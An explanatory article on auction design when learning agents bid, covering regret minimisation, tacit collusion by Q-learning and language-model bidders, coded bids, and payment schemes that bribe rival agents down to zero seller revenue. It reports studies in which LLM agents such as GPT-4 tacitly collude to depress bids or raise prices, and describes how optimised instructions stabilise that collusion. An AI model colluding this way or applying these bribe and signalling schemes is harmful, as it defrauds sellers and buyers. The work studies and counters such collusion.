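# Mechanism design when learning agents can make side arrangements

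## Auctions, learning agents and the assumption that nothing happens outside

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information. For example, a seller does not know what an advertising slot is worth to each buyer, and the buyers have good reasons not to reveal it. According to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, Leonid Hurwicz, who started the field in 1960, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is the allocation (who gets the item) and the payments. The designer chooses the rule, works out how self-interested participants will respond, and judges the rule by the result.

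Many auction participants are now programs. Advertisers who buy space on web pages typically state a goal and leave the bidding to software that learns from earlier auctions. This software can also pay a rival's software, bind itself by contract, exchange messages, or run under the same operator as the rival. Any of these that the mechanism's rules do not cover is a side arrangement. An auction that works well without side arrangements can earn its seller little or nothing once bidders make them, because the standard model assumes that nothing outside the auction affects a bidder's payoff.

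### First-price and second-price auctions

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid that the others do not see, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid.

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other participants do. In a second-price auction, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is dominant. Suppose the item is worth $v$ to you and the highest competing bid is $c$. If $c$ is below $v$, a bid of $v$ wins at price $c$ and earns you $v - c$. Any other bid above $c$ earns the same, and a bid below $c$ loses and earns nothing. If $c$ is above $v$, winning would mean paying more than the item is worth to you, so it is best to lose, and a bid of $v$ loses. Economists call an auction with this property truthful, or incentive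 compatible.

The first-price auction has no dominant strategy. A lower bid reduces the price but also the chance of winning, and the best bid depends on how the others bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that if bidders are risk-neutral and draw their values independently from the same distribution, first-price and second-price auctions both give the item to the bidder who values it most and bring the seller the same expected revenue (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats*, 2020). When the bidders' distributions differ, the second-price auction still gives the item to the bidder who values it most, but the first-price auction may not.

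All of this rests on a formula for what a bidder gets out of the auction:

$$u_i = v_i\,x_i(b) - p_i(b)$$

Here $b$ is the list of all bids, $x_i$ is 1 if bidder $i$ wins and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is what bidder $i$ pays the seller. Rivals affect bidder $i$ only through the allocation and the price. The argument for truthful bidding relies on this, because it assumes that every losing bid earns nothing.

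Suppose a second-price auction has two bidders, a high bidder who values the item at 1 and a low bidder who values it at 0.5. If both bid truthfully, the high bidder wins, pays 0.5 and gains 0.5, while the low bidder earns nothing. Now suppose the high bidder promises to pay the low bidder 0.05 for bidding zero. The high bidder still does best by bidding 1, since the promise depends only on the other bid. Against a bid of 1, the low bidder earns 0.05 from bidding zero and nothing from any other losing bid, so the low bidder's best bid moves from 0.5 to 0. The high bidder then pays the seller nothing for the item and gains 0.95 after paying the low bidder.

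The low bidder no longer has a dominant strategy. Bidding zero beats bidding 0.5 only if the rival bids more than 0.45, because against a lower bid, winning the auction earns more than the bribe. This dependence on the rival's bid makes the same promise much less effective in a first-price auction. If the low bidder bids zero there, the high bidder will want to cut its own bid to just above zero, and the low bidder can then earn almost 0.5 by outbidding it, about ten times the bribe. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, found the same difference for cartels in general. A cartel that cannot control its members' bids can remove all competition among them at a second-price auction, but not at a first-price one.

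This is consistent with Vickrey, because truthfulness protects an auction only against a bidder who acts alone. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) shows that coalitions of any size are viable in the second-price auction and that each member gains more as the coalition grows. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure that software agents use to trade, lists resistance to collusion as a separate requirement from incentive compatibility.

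### What it means for an agent to learn

A learning agent is a program that picks actions for its user in a repeated game and adjusts them based on past payoffs. In online advertising, these agents play thousands or even millions of auctions an hour (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024, *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*). Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that persistent participants' bids in such auctions move in cycles and generally look like the output of algorithms.

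Theorists rarely know which algorithm a company runs, so they reason from a property that many algorithms share. Write $a_i^t$ for the action of agent $i$ in round $t$ and $a_{-i}^t$ for everyone else's. The agent's average regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Regret}_i = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\right]$$

which is how much more the agent would have earned per round with the best single fixed action in hindsight. A no-regret agent drives this to zero or below as $T$ grows, whatever the others do. One standard method, exponential weights (also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge), plays each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$, its expected regret is at most $2h\sqrt{\ln k / T}$. For 100 possible bids, payoffs up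 to 1 and 10,000 auctions, that comes to about 0.04 per auction.

Swap regret is a stricter measure:

$$\text{SwapRegret}_i = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(f(a_i^t), a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\right]$$

The maximum is now over every rule $f$ that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one. An agent has low swap regret if, for each bid it used, no other bid would have done noticeably better in the rounds where it used that bid.

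Both measures grade results. The term mean-based learner describes behaviour instead. Let $\sigma_{a,t}$ be the total payoff that action $a$ would have earned up to round $t$. An algorithm is mean-based if, whenever

$$\sigma_{a,t} < \sigma_{b,t} - \gamma T$$

for some other action $b$, it plays $a$ with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Put plainly, it almost never plays something whose record is clearly worse than another option's. Exponential weights is mean-based, and so are many other common no-regret algorithms.

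When several no-regret agents play each other, their joint record approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $D$ over everyone's actions such that, for every player $i$ and every fixed action $a'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\left[u_i(a)\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\left[u_i(a', a_{-i})\right]$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and tells each player its part, and no player would do better by committing to one fixed action before hearing that part. A record of play forms such an equilibrium if and only if no player has regret. Likewise, it forms a correlated equilibrium, in which players would still want to follow the mediator after hearing their own instructions, if and only if no player has swap regret.

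### Why the agents need not reach a Nash equilibrium

Economists usually predict behaviour with Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently and each one's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but there are many other coarse correlated equilibria, and some are much worse for a seller.

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives a small example for the first-price auction. Two bidders both value the item at 1. Their agents always bid the same amount as each other, and spend a quarter of the rounds at each of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. If a coin toss settles ties, each agent earns about 0.271 per round. No fixed bid does better. Bidding just above 0.46 wins half the rounds and earns about 0.27, and bidding just above 0.64 or 0.73 earns about the same. So neither agent has any regret, though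 the seller collects 0.46 on average, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium. The agents do have swap regret, because an agent that raised each of its bids slightly would win every round and nearly double its earnings.

Some no-regret agents would play this way. Kolumbus and Nisan describe a pair of agents that follow an agreed schedule of bids as long as both keep to it, and switch to an ordinary learning algorithm if either deviates. Whether commonly used algorithms reach similar outcomes without such a schedule depends on the auction format and the algorithm.

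*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that in a simple market with two sellers, certain no-regret agents reach arbitrarily high prices even though the Nash prices are finite.

Even without collusion, learning agents may never settle into an equilibrium, because they react to what has already happened and their reactions can cycle. If two players of rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to whatever beats the other's current move, they will repeat the same six pairs of moves forever. The frequency of each move settles down, but the players keep switching. A cleverer algorithm would not obviously solve the problem, since computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, under standard assumptions, even for two players. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report that no known learning process is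 both easy to compute at each step and sure to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. They conjecture that none exists unless computing the equilibria is itself easy.

### Agents play the auction, users play a game about their agents

A person or firm that deploys a learning agent to bid, called the agent's user, still decides what to tell the agent and what to let it do. This creates two levels of play. The agents bid against each other round after round at the lower level, while the users choose how to set up their agents at the upper level. Each user's payoff is the long-run average of their results from the rounds of bidding.

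At the upper level, where users choose what to tell their agents, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that a user can gain by lying to its own agent. A no-regret agent does about as well as any fixed action could against the others' play, but a lie can change that play because the other agents are learning from what this one does. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, with a market price of 1 minus total output and a cost of 1/2 per unit. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm instead tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, its agent expands output to 1/4, the rival's agent learns to cut back to 1/8, and the firm that lied earns 1/32. When each firm tells the lie that is best for it given the other's, each earns 1/50, which is less than they earn when both are honest.

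Users make side arrangements on the upper level. In the model of Kolumbus and colleagues, each user chooses a payment policy, a rule for what its agent pays each other agent after each outcome, and the agents then learn from payoffs that include these transfers. The game in which users choose their policies is called the payment game. The bribe of 0.05 above is a payment policy of the simplest kind. The agent that receives it only has to learn, over many rounds, that bidding zero pays better, and it can do so without understanding the scheme.

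### Four kinds of side arrangement

Payments require the least from the agent that receives them, but they need a way to move money and a condition that the payer can check. Moving the money is the easier part. Sun and colleagues cover several protocols through which agents can already authorise payments, including AP2, x402 and MPP, and Kolumbus and colleagues point out that trading bots on blockchains routinely pay for priority in the order of transactions. The condition can be hard to check because a sealed-bid auction may never reveal the losing bids. The second-price format helps the briber, since a winner who pays zero knows that every rival bid zero. The payer's user must also keep the policy in place long enough for the other agents to learn from it.

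A binding commitment fixes in advance what a participant will do, perhaps depending on what others do or have committed to do. It needs something that makes breaking it impossible or expensive, such as a court or an escrow (an account that holds funds and releases them when a condition is met). Courts are little use to an illegal cartel, so software enforcement would matter more. But Sun and colleagues found that an escrow can work as designed and still release money on an approval that is poor evidence of what was delivered. A contract about bids has the same problem if nobody trustworthy can certify the bids.

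To exchange messages, agents need only a channel and a shared way to interpret them. Nothing enforces the messages, so an offer such as "I will stay out of this auction if you stay out of the next" changes behaviour only if the receiver has reason to believe it and the sender has reason to follow through.

A shared operator is one company that runs the agents of several competing users. It can submit the bids that suit the group, so the agents need no transfers or promises between them. But it must control those bids, and its clients must keep delegating to it even when its plan has them lose. Marshall and Marx distinguish this kind of cartel, which controls its members' bids, from a weaker kind.

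Tacit collusion is separate from all of these and occurs when prices or bids favour the participants even though they have exchanged no messages or payments and made no contract. The four-bid pattern above would be an example if two agents arrived at it by learning alone.

### Revenue and efficiency are different goals

The harm a side arrangement does depends on the designer's goal. A private seller usually wants revenue. A government that sells radio spectrum may care at least as much about efficiency, meaning the licences go to the companies that value them most. The two goals can conflict even without side arrangements. For example, a minimum bid can raise expected revenue, but it leaves the item unsold whenever nobody values it that highly.

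Money that passes between bidders, or from a bidder to the seller, redistributes the gains without changing their total. In the example with values 1 and 0.5, the bribe cut revenue from 0.5 to zero but didn't reduce efficiency, since the item still went to the bidder who valued it at 1. Outside auctions, payments can raise the total. Kolumbus and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In their version, payments between the agents raise the combined payoff from 2/3 to either 1 or 2, depending on which player pays. In the first-price auction, both revenue and efficiency fall, but revenue falls much more. When the high bidder chooses the payment that suits it best, the seller loses more than half the revenue, while the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder, which wastes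 at most about 9 percent of its value.

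## Low revenue without any side arrangement

Learning agents can lower a seller's revenue through tacit collusion alone, with no messages, contracts or payments among them. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) uses "tacit collusion" for outcomes in which the seller earns less than in the Nash equilibrium of a single auction. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) calls collusion explicit if the participants communicate on the side, and tacit if they rely only on information the market makes public.

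A designer needs to know how large this loss is before deciding how much to spend on preventing side arrangements. In the earlier example with values of 1 and 0.5, a bribe cut the revenue of a second-price auction from 0.5 to zero. But if learning agents would have paid 0.27 without the bribe, stopping it recovers only 0.27.

The worry about tacit collusion among algorithms began with pricing. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had algorithms repeatedly set prices for competing firms, with each algorithm able to react to past prices. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the Nash price. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024), they kept prices high by punishing deviations for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation.

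Pricing results are relevant to auctions. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) note in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* that a first-price auction is equivalent to price competition in which the firm with the lowest price takes every customer. If production costs nothing and the highest possible price is 1, charging $p$ is like bidding $1-p$ for an item worth 1. The match is less close for the market that Calvano and co-authors studied, where the firms sold different products and a firm that charged more than its rivals kept some of its customers.

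### Agents that minimize regret

Kolumbus and Nisan simulated second-price auctions between two multiplicative-weights agents with values of 1 and 0.5. The high-value agent won nearly every auction, as standard theory predicts, but it paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

Early on, both agents bid more or less at random. The high-value agent soon learns that bids above 0.5 always win while lower bids sometimes lose, so it stops making the lower ones. After that, the low-value agent earns zero whatever it bids, so its algorithm no longer favors one bid over another, and its bid probabilities stay roughly where they were when it last won. They lean towards higher bids, which won more often at the start, but the agent still makes low bids too. The winner pays the low-value agent's bid, which would average 0.25 if those bids were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

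Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the price stays below the second-highest value when bidders use multiplicative weights, and their simulations gave similar results for another common algorithm and for an auction of several ad slots. They expect the seller to lose less in real ad auctions, which have many advertisers with varying values. Although the seller loses revenue, this is not quite collusion by Banchio and Skrzypacz's definition, because a bidder who is sure to lose can bid anything below its value in a Nash equilibrium.

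The low price also gives some users a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and the rival values it at 0.5. If the user tells its agent the truth, the agent always loses. If the user claims a value of 1, the agent wins at an average price of about 0.27, and the user gains about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the bidder who values it less, so efficiency falls too. Exaggerating more lowers the price further, towards half the rival's reported value, because the rival's agent gets fewer early wins from which to learn that high bids are better.

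A long enough initial phase of random bids might prevent this. Kolumbus and Nisan cite work by Feng and colleagues in which agents came to bid truthfully after such a phase.

First-price auctions raised more revenue with the same kind of agent. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the play of two mean-based agents converges to a stable distribution, the high-value agent almost always wins and pays roughly the second-highest value. The four-bid pattern from the previous section, in which both agents bid 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 together, shows why low bids can't last. A fixed bid of 0 would have earned 0.125 per round, since it wins only half the ties at 0, while a fixed bid of 0.01 would have earned almost twice that. Because 0 would have earned so much less, a mean-based agent would stop bidding it. The same reasoning then applies to whichever bid is now lowest, until both agents bid close to the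 lower of the two values.

Users of such agents therefore face, in effect, an ordinary second-price auction, and none gains noticeably by misreporting. The theorem assumes convergence. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that multiplicative-weights agents always converge here, though convergence was very slow in their simulations when the two values were equal.

The result does not extend to first-price auctions with two ad slots. Kolumbus and Nisan studied two users who each value a click at 1, in an auction where the lower slot attracts half as many clicks as the upper one. When both users reported truthfully, the seller collected 31 percent of the total value, close to the 33 percent it would get in Nash equilibrium. But truthful reporting is not an equilibrium between the users. In equilibrium, one user claims the highest value it can and the other claims about 0.54, which leaves the seller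 11 percent. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money.

### Agents that use Q-learning

Q-learning is a popular method for learning from trial and error, and Calvano and co-authors used it for their pricing algorithms. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(b)$ of what each bid $b$ is worth, counting future profit as well as immediate profit. After it bids $b$ and earns $r$, it updates that estimate:

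$$Q(b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(b) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(b')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future payoffs count. The agent usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. In the basic version, the agent updates only the estimate for the bid it just made.

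Banchio and Skrzypacz had two of these agents compete for an item worth 1 to both of them, with 19 possible bids from 0.05 to 0.95. They ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and did not reveal either agent's bids to the other. In second-price auctions, the agents ended up bidding 0.95, the Nash equilibrium. In first-price auctions, the seller earned only 0.24 on average.

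Punishment of the kind that Calvano and co-authors found is an unlikely explanation, because these agents keep no record of past bids beyond their estimates. Nor would the theory of repeated games have predicted such a gap between the formats. Suppose bidders agree to make the lowest bid and respond to any deviation by bidding competitively forever. With $m$ possible bids, this is sustainable if

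$$\gamma \ge \frac{m-2}{2m-3}\ \text{(first-price)}, \qquad \gamma \ge \frac{m}{2m-1}\ \text{(second-price)}$$

For 19 bids, the thresholds are 0.49 and 0.51, so the two formats should be about equally vulnerable.

Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the gap to what the winner learns. Suppose both agents in a first-price auction bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. One then discovers that bidding 0.35 wins every time and earns 0.65. The other starts losing, tries different bids, and may also settle on 0.35. Each now earns only 0.325, less than the 0.35 it earned when both bid 0.30, so both drift back down. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid does not affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid towards the rival's.

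Banchio and Skrzypacz checked this explanation against several others. Collusion faded gradually as they changed the payment rule in small steps from first-price to second-price. Only the pure second-price auction has a dominant strategy, so the lack of one can't be the main cause. Restricting the agents to trying neighbouring bids made little difference. When the agents started at a collusive pair of bids and explored enough, only the second-price auction returned to competition. When the researchers biased exploration towards low bids, collusion appeared in both formats.

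More competition helped the seller, but not reliably. Adding a third agent made collusion harder at $\gamma = 0.99$, but collusion returned at $\gamma = 0.999$. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) also reports tacit collusion among learning bidders in simulated electricity markets, particularly when the network was congested.

### Why the two formats change places

Kolumbus and Nisan found low revenue in second-price auctions, while Banchio and Skrzypacz found it in first-price auctions. Two differences between the studies together seem to explain most of this contrast.

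In the first-price auction, revenue depends on how the agents update. Multiplicative weights scores every bid after every round, including the bids the agent did not make. Basic Q-learning updates only the estimate for the bid the agent made, so its estimate can still show 0.30 as profitable after the rival has moved to 0.35. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this by giving each agent the minimum bid that would have won, which let it calculate what every bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. A bid of 0.30 against a rival's 0.35 earns nothing, so its estimate fell and the agents did not drift back to it. Bids rose almost to the competitive level, as the theorem about mean-based agents would suggest.

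In the second-price auction, the difference lies mainly in the agents' values. Kolumbus and Nisan's low-value agent eventually always loses and no bid would help, so it stops learning. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both agents a value of 1 and capped bids at 0.95, so a losing agent could always earn something by bidding higher. They name unequal values as an open question for their results.

Therefore, neither study supports a general ranking of the formats. The first-price collusion also depends on the choice of algorithm. Bichler and colleagues reproduced it, but it disappeared when they changed the settings of the Q-learning agents, and they found no collusion when Q-learning agents faced other popular algorithms. They conclude that collusion is the exception in these auctions.

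They offer another reason why a seller might earn less after moving to a first-price auction. Companies that bid for advertisers often maximize return on investment, $(v-p)/p$, instead of profit, $v-p$. When few such bidders compete, the second-price auction brings in more revenue even in equilibrium. So a drop in revenue after a change of format is weak evidence of collusion.

### Revealing the price to beat

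An attractive remedy is to tell bidders the minimum winning bid, because this costs the platform little. Google began doing this in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions for display advertising from second-price to first-price.

Pricing experiments give some further support. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which the cheaper firm takes all customers. When both algorithms could work out what every price would have earned, prices became competitive within 10,000 rounds. When neither algorithm did so, prices took a median of 600,000 rounds to become competitive. Slow learning can therefore keep prices uncompetitive for a long time, even without lasting collusion.

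The effect may reverse in other auction formats. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues simulated Q-learning bidders with unequal values in the generalized second-price auction, which search engines use to sell ads. The seller's revenue was substantially higher when bidders had less detailed data about rival bids.

Banchio and Skrzypacz themselves warn that disclosure could backfire. Their agents used the information only to score their own bids, but a different agent could remember its rival's bids and respond to them. Such agents could learn bid rotation, for example, in which bidders take turns to win. This is easy to sustain in a second-price auction because the bidder whose turn it is can bid high, which makes it unprofitable for the other to break the pattern but doesn't raise the price the winner pays as long as the other bids low. With 19 possible bids, the required discount factor is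 only about 0.03, compared with about 0.62 in a first-price auction with many possible bids.

### Bidders that run on language models

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, need no long training period in the auction and can read the record of past rounds as text. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in a first-price auction modelled on Banchio and Skrzypacz's. Two GPT-4 agents that valued the item equally bid for 300 rounds. Each could see its last 100 rounds and its own notes, and was told the minimum winning bid.

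Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 12 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit and to explore. One also reminded it that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. Agents reminded about payments each earned 11.5 percent of the item's value per round on average, which leaves the seller about 77 percent. Agents reminded about winning each earned 0.6 percent, which leaves the seller nearly all of the value.

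Both reminders are true and neither mentions collusion, so a platform would find it hard to ban either. The agents also bid low even though they had the information that restored competition between Q-learning agents. The experiment is small and dates from March 2024, but when Fish and colleagues repeated their main pricing experiment with the much newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was still 1.79, between the Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

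The pricing experiments also examined why prices were high. Replacing an agent's written reasoning at one point in a run with text about avoiding a price war led the agent to set substantially higher prices. This suggests that concern about price wars helps keep prices up. This mechanism differs from the drift that Banchio and Skrzypacz describe and is closer to the punishment that Calvano and co-authors found.

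*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (Tolety, 2025) studies LLM bidders in repeated Dutch auctions, where bidders decide when to accept an offer that changes over time. In these auctions the platform pays the bidders, so they gain if everyone holds out for a better payout. Several models held out in small auctions without communicating, but competition returned as the number of bidders rose. Tolety concludes that changing the structure of the market can do more to prevent collusion than limiting the models' capabilities.

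Most of these experiments pit an agent against a copy of itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the agents differ, using a repeated pricing game and agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. A patient agent had instructions to maximize profit over a long horizon, while a myopic one had instructions to maximize immediate profit.

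| Agents in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One LLM agent, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One LLM agent, one Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
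| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

Differences between the agents in patience, data and type of algorithm all weakened collusion. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The figure for three agents suggests that each extra competitor may not help, although those agents took longer to coordinate. Keppo and colleagues also found that explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected the agents' behaviour, which is useful only if users have a reason to give them.

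Collina and colleagues reach a related conclusion by theory. They start from an equilibrium in which $N$ sellers may sustain high prices, and let one seller with at most the median profit switch to a no-regret strategy. The average market price then falls to at most about

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}$$

of the maximum. With ten sellers that is 0.33, but with two it is 0.85, so the guarantee does little in the two-bidder auctions discussed here. It also fails if the other agents can adapt to whoever has switched.

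Instructions can also make collusion more stable. Tian had a language model repeatedly revise a set of instructions shared by two competing pricing agents, using records of the agents' past results. Total profit hardly changed, but after three rounds of revision the agents' prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to the monopoly level. The improvement carried over to markets not used in the revisions. Tests with hand-written instructions may therefore understate how stable collusion becomes once users optimize their instructions for profit.

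Prices also depend on how a user connects the model to the market. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, LLM agents that were given the raw history of rival prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that were given only summaries of their own profits, and occasionally chose a probability distribution over prices, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

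### Signals sent through bids

Bidders can also communicate through the auction itself by putting messages in their bids, which economists call code bidding. Suppose a company is bidding for several radio licences and a rival outbids it on licence 378. The company responds by raising the price of a licence the rival wants, with a bid that ends in the digits 378. Under the rules, this is an ordinary bid, but the rival can read it as an offer to stop bidding on that licence if the rival stops bidding on licence 378.

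*Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency* (Das, Sarkar and Jadhav, 2026) reports code bidding in e-NAM, India's online market for farm produce, and classifies it as tacit collusion. The study covers vegetable auctions in two West Bengal markets, where each lot drew one to seven bids. The same small group of traders meets repeatedly and can see recent arrivals and sales, which makes it easier to divide the market. But the public data leave out losing bids and the full bidding history, so the evidence for signalling is indirect. Prices could also be low simply because few traders bid.

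A designer can reasonably count such signals as part of the mechanism. They travel only through what the auction accepts and reveals, so the designer can weaken them by rounding bids to coarse steps, hiding who made them, or publishing less about them. These changes would not stop bidders who exchange messages elsewhere. But if the bidders agreed beforehand on what the digits mean, that agreement is a side arrangement, even though every later signal passes through the auction. A court might treat a coded bid as communication whatever the designer calls it.

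The Q-learning agents in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiments could not have used such a code because they had no memory of individual bids, but an LLM agent with the full bidding history might be able to. This makes disclosure a harder choice for the designer, because publishing the exact minimum winning bid helps simple learners compete but also reveals the digits of a rival's bid. Rounding the published figure would remove most of the code while still letting an agent estimate what its other bids would have earned.

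## Payments between bidding agents in first-price and second-price auctions

The agents in the last section could lower the seller's revenue only through their bids. An agent that can also pay a rival has a more direct method, because a payment changes what the rival's agent earns from each bid and therefore what it learns to do. The earlier example of a 0.05 bribe in a second-price auction did not show whether users would choose to pay bribes, or whether a rival would respond with its own offer. Kolumbus and colleagues answer both questions by analysing the choice of payments as a game between users.

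### The payment game

In the model, the agents of $n$ users play an underlying game, such as an auction, for $T$ rounds. Every agent is no-regret, and some results also require the agents to be mean-based.

Before the first round, each user $i$ picks a payment policy, which sets an amount $p_{ij}(a)$ between 0 and a large cap $M$ for every other agent $j$ and every joint action $a$. After each round, agent $i$ pays each agent $j$ the amount set for the joint action the agents just took. The money comes out of user $i$'s own earnings, and nobody outside the game adds any.

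If the agents' joint action in round $t$ is $a^t$, agent $i$ earns

$$w_i^t = u_i(a^t) + \sum_{j\neq i}\left[\,p_{ji}(a^t) - p_{ij}(a^t)\right]$$

The first term is the payoff from the underlying game, and the sum is what the agent receives from the others minus what it pays them. The agent learns from $w_i^t$, and the user's payoff is its long-run average:

$$U_i = \lim_{T\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_i^t\right]$$

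The model ignores money that an agent wastes while learning, as long as the waste per round shrinks to zero. If a user would do equally well with or without making a payment, the model assumes that the user does not pay.

Users choose their policies once, at the same time, and keep them fixed long enough for the agents' regret to vanish. They are also assumed to know each other's values. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) tries to remove this second assumption.

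A payment can depend on the payer's own action as well as on the rival's, so users can use payments to control their own agents. For example, if a user's policy pays a rival a very large sum whenever the user's own agent bids anything other than 1, the agent will soon learn to bid 1, because every other bid brings a heavy loss.

A game is stable for a given set of agents if, for large enough $T$, paying nothing is an equilibrium of the payment game, meaning that no user gains by introducing payments when nobody else makes any. A game is simply called stable if this holds for every set of no-regret agents. To show that a game is not stable for some set of agents, it is enough to find one payment policy that would benefit one user, though the users may end up with quite different policies once they all respond to each other.

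### Zero revenue in the second-price auction

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that a second-price auction in which the two highest values differ is not stable, no matter which no-regret agents the users have. They also prove that the payment game has an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in which the bidders keep the full value of the item and the seller's revenue vanishes. In an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no user can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing policy. Here $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small but not zero, because the user who pays the bribe would always prefer to pay slightly less.

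The proof constructs the equilibrium. Number the bidders so that $v_1 > v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_n$, and call bidder 1 the high user. All the other users pay nothing. The high user's policy has two parts:

- If its own agent bids $v_1$, it pays $\varepsilon/(n-1)$ to each rival that bid zero.
- If its own agent bids anything else, it pays $M/(n-1)$ to every rival, where $M$ is more than $2nv_1$.

The second part is a penalty $M$ that the high user's own agent pays for any bid other than $v_1$. Suppose the highest rival bid is $c$. If $c$ is at most $v_1$, a bid of $v_1$ wins and earns $v_1 - c$, less at most $\varepsilon$ in bribes. Any other bid earns at most $v_1 - c - M$ if it wins and $-M$ if it loses. If $c$ is above $v_1$, a bid of $v_1$ loses and costs at most $\varepsilon$, while any other bid costs at least $M$. Bidding $v_1$ is therefore strictly better in every case, so any no-regret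 agent will learn to do it almost always and will then almost never pay the penalty.

Without the penalty, $v_1$ would only be tied for the high agent's best bid, even though bidding one's value is dominant in a second-price auction. If every rival bids zero, any positive bid wins at a price of zero, so the high agent has no reason to prefer a bid of 1 to a bid of 0.01. The same kind of indifference stopped the low-value agent from learning in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations. If the high agent drifted to very low bids, its rivals could easily outbid it and might earn more from winning than from the bribe.

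When the high agent reliably bids $v_1$, each rival can outbid it and pay more than the item is worth to the rival, lose with a positive bid and earn nothing, or bid zero and collect $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. So every rival bids zero. The high user wins at a price of zero and earns $v_1 - \varepsilon$, nearly the full value of the item. The seller collects revenue only in the early rounds, and its average revenue per round tends to zero.

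The bribe can be tiny because the outcome it produces is already a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary second-price auction. A rival facing a bid of $v_1$ cannot profit from winning, so it loses nothing by bidding zero. The bribe only has to make bidding zero slightly better than the other losing bids.

### Whether a rival would make a counter-offer

A rival could try to pay the high user's agent to bid low and so win the item. With three or more bidders, this costs too much. The rival would have to pay the high user's agent at least $M - v_1$ to offset the penalty, and would get back only its own share of that penalty, $M/(n-1)$. With three bidders, a highest value of 1 and a cap of 7, the rival pays at least 6 and gets back 3.5, a net cost of at least 2.5 for an item worth less than 1 to it.

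With two bidders, the only rival receives the whole penalty and could refund it at no net cost. Kolumbus and colleagues argue that refunding it would not help the rival. Taking $v_1 = 1$, they reason that the high agent can still earn at least $1-\varepsilon$ by bidding 1, so it will use a refunded bid only if that bid wins at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the time. The rival would then win too rarely to make up for the bribes it gives up.

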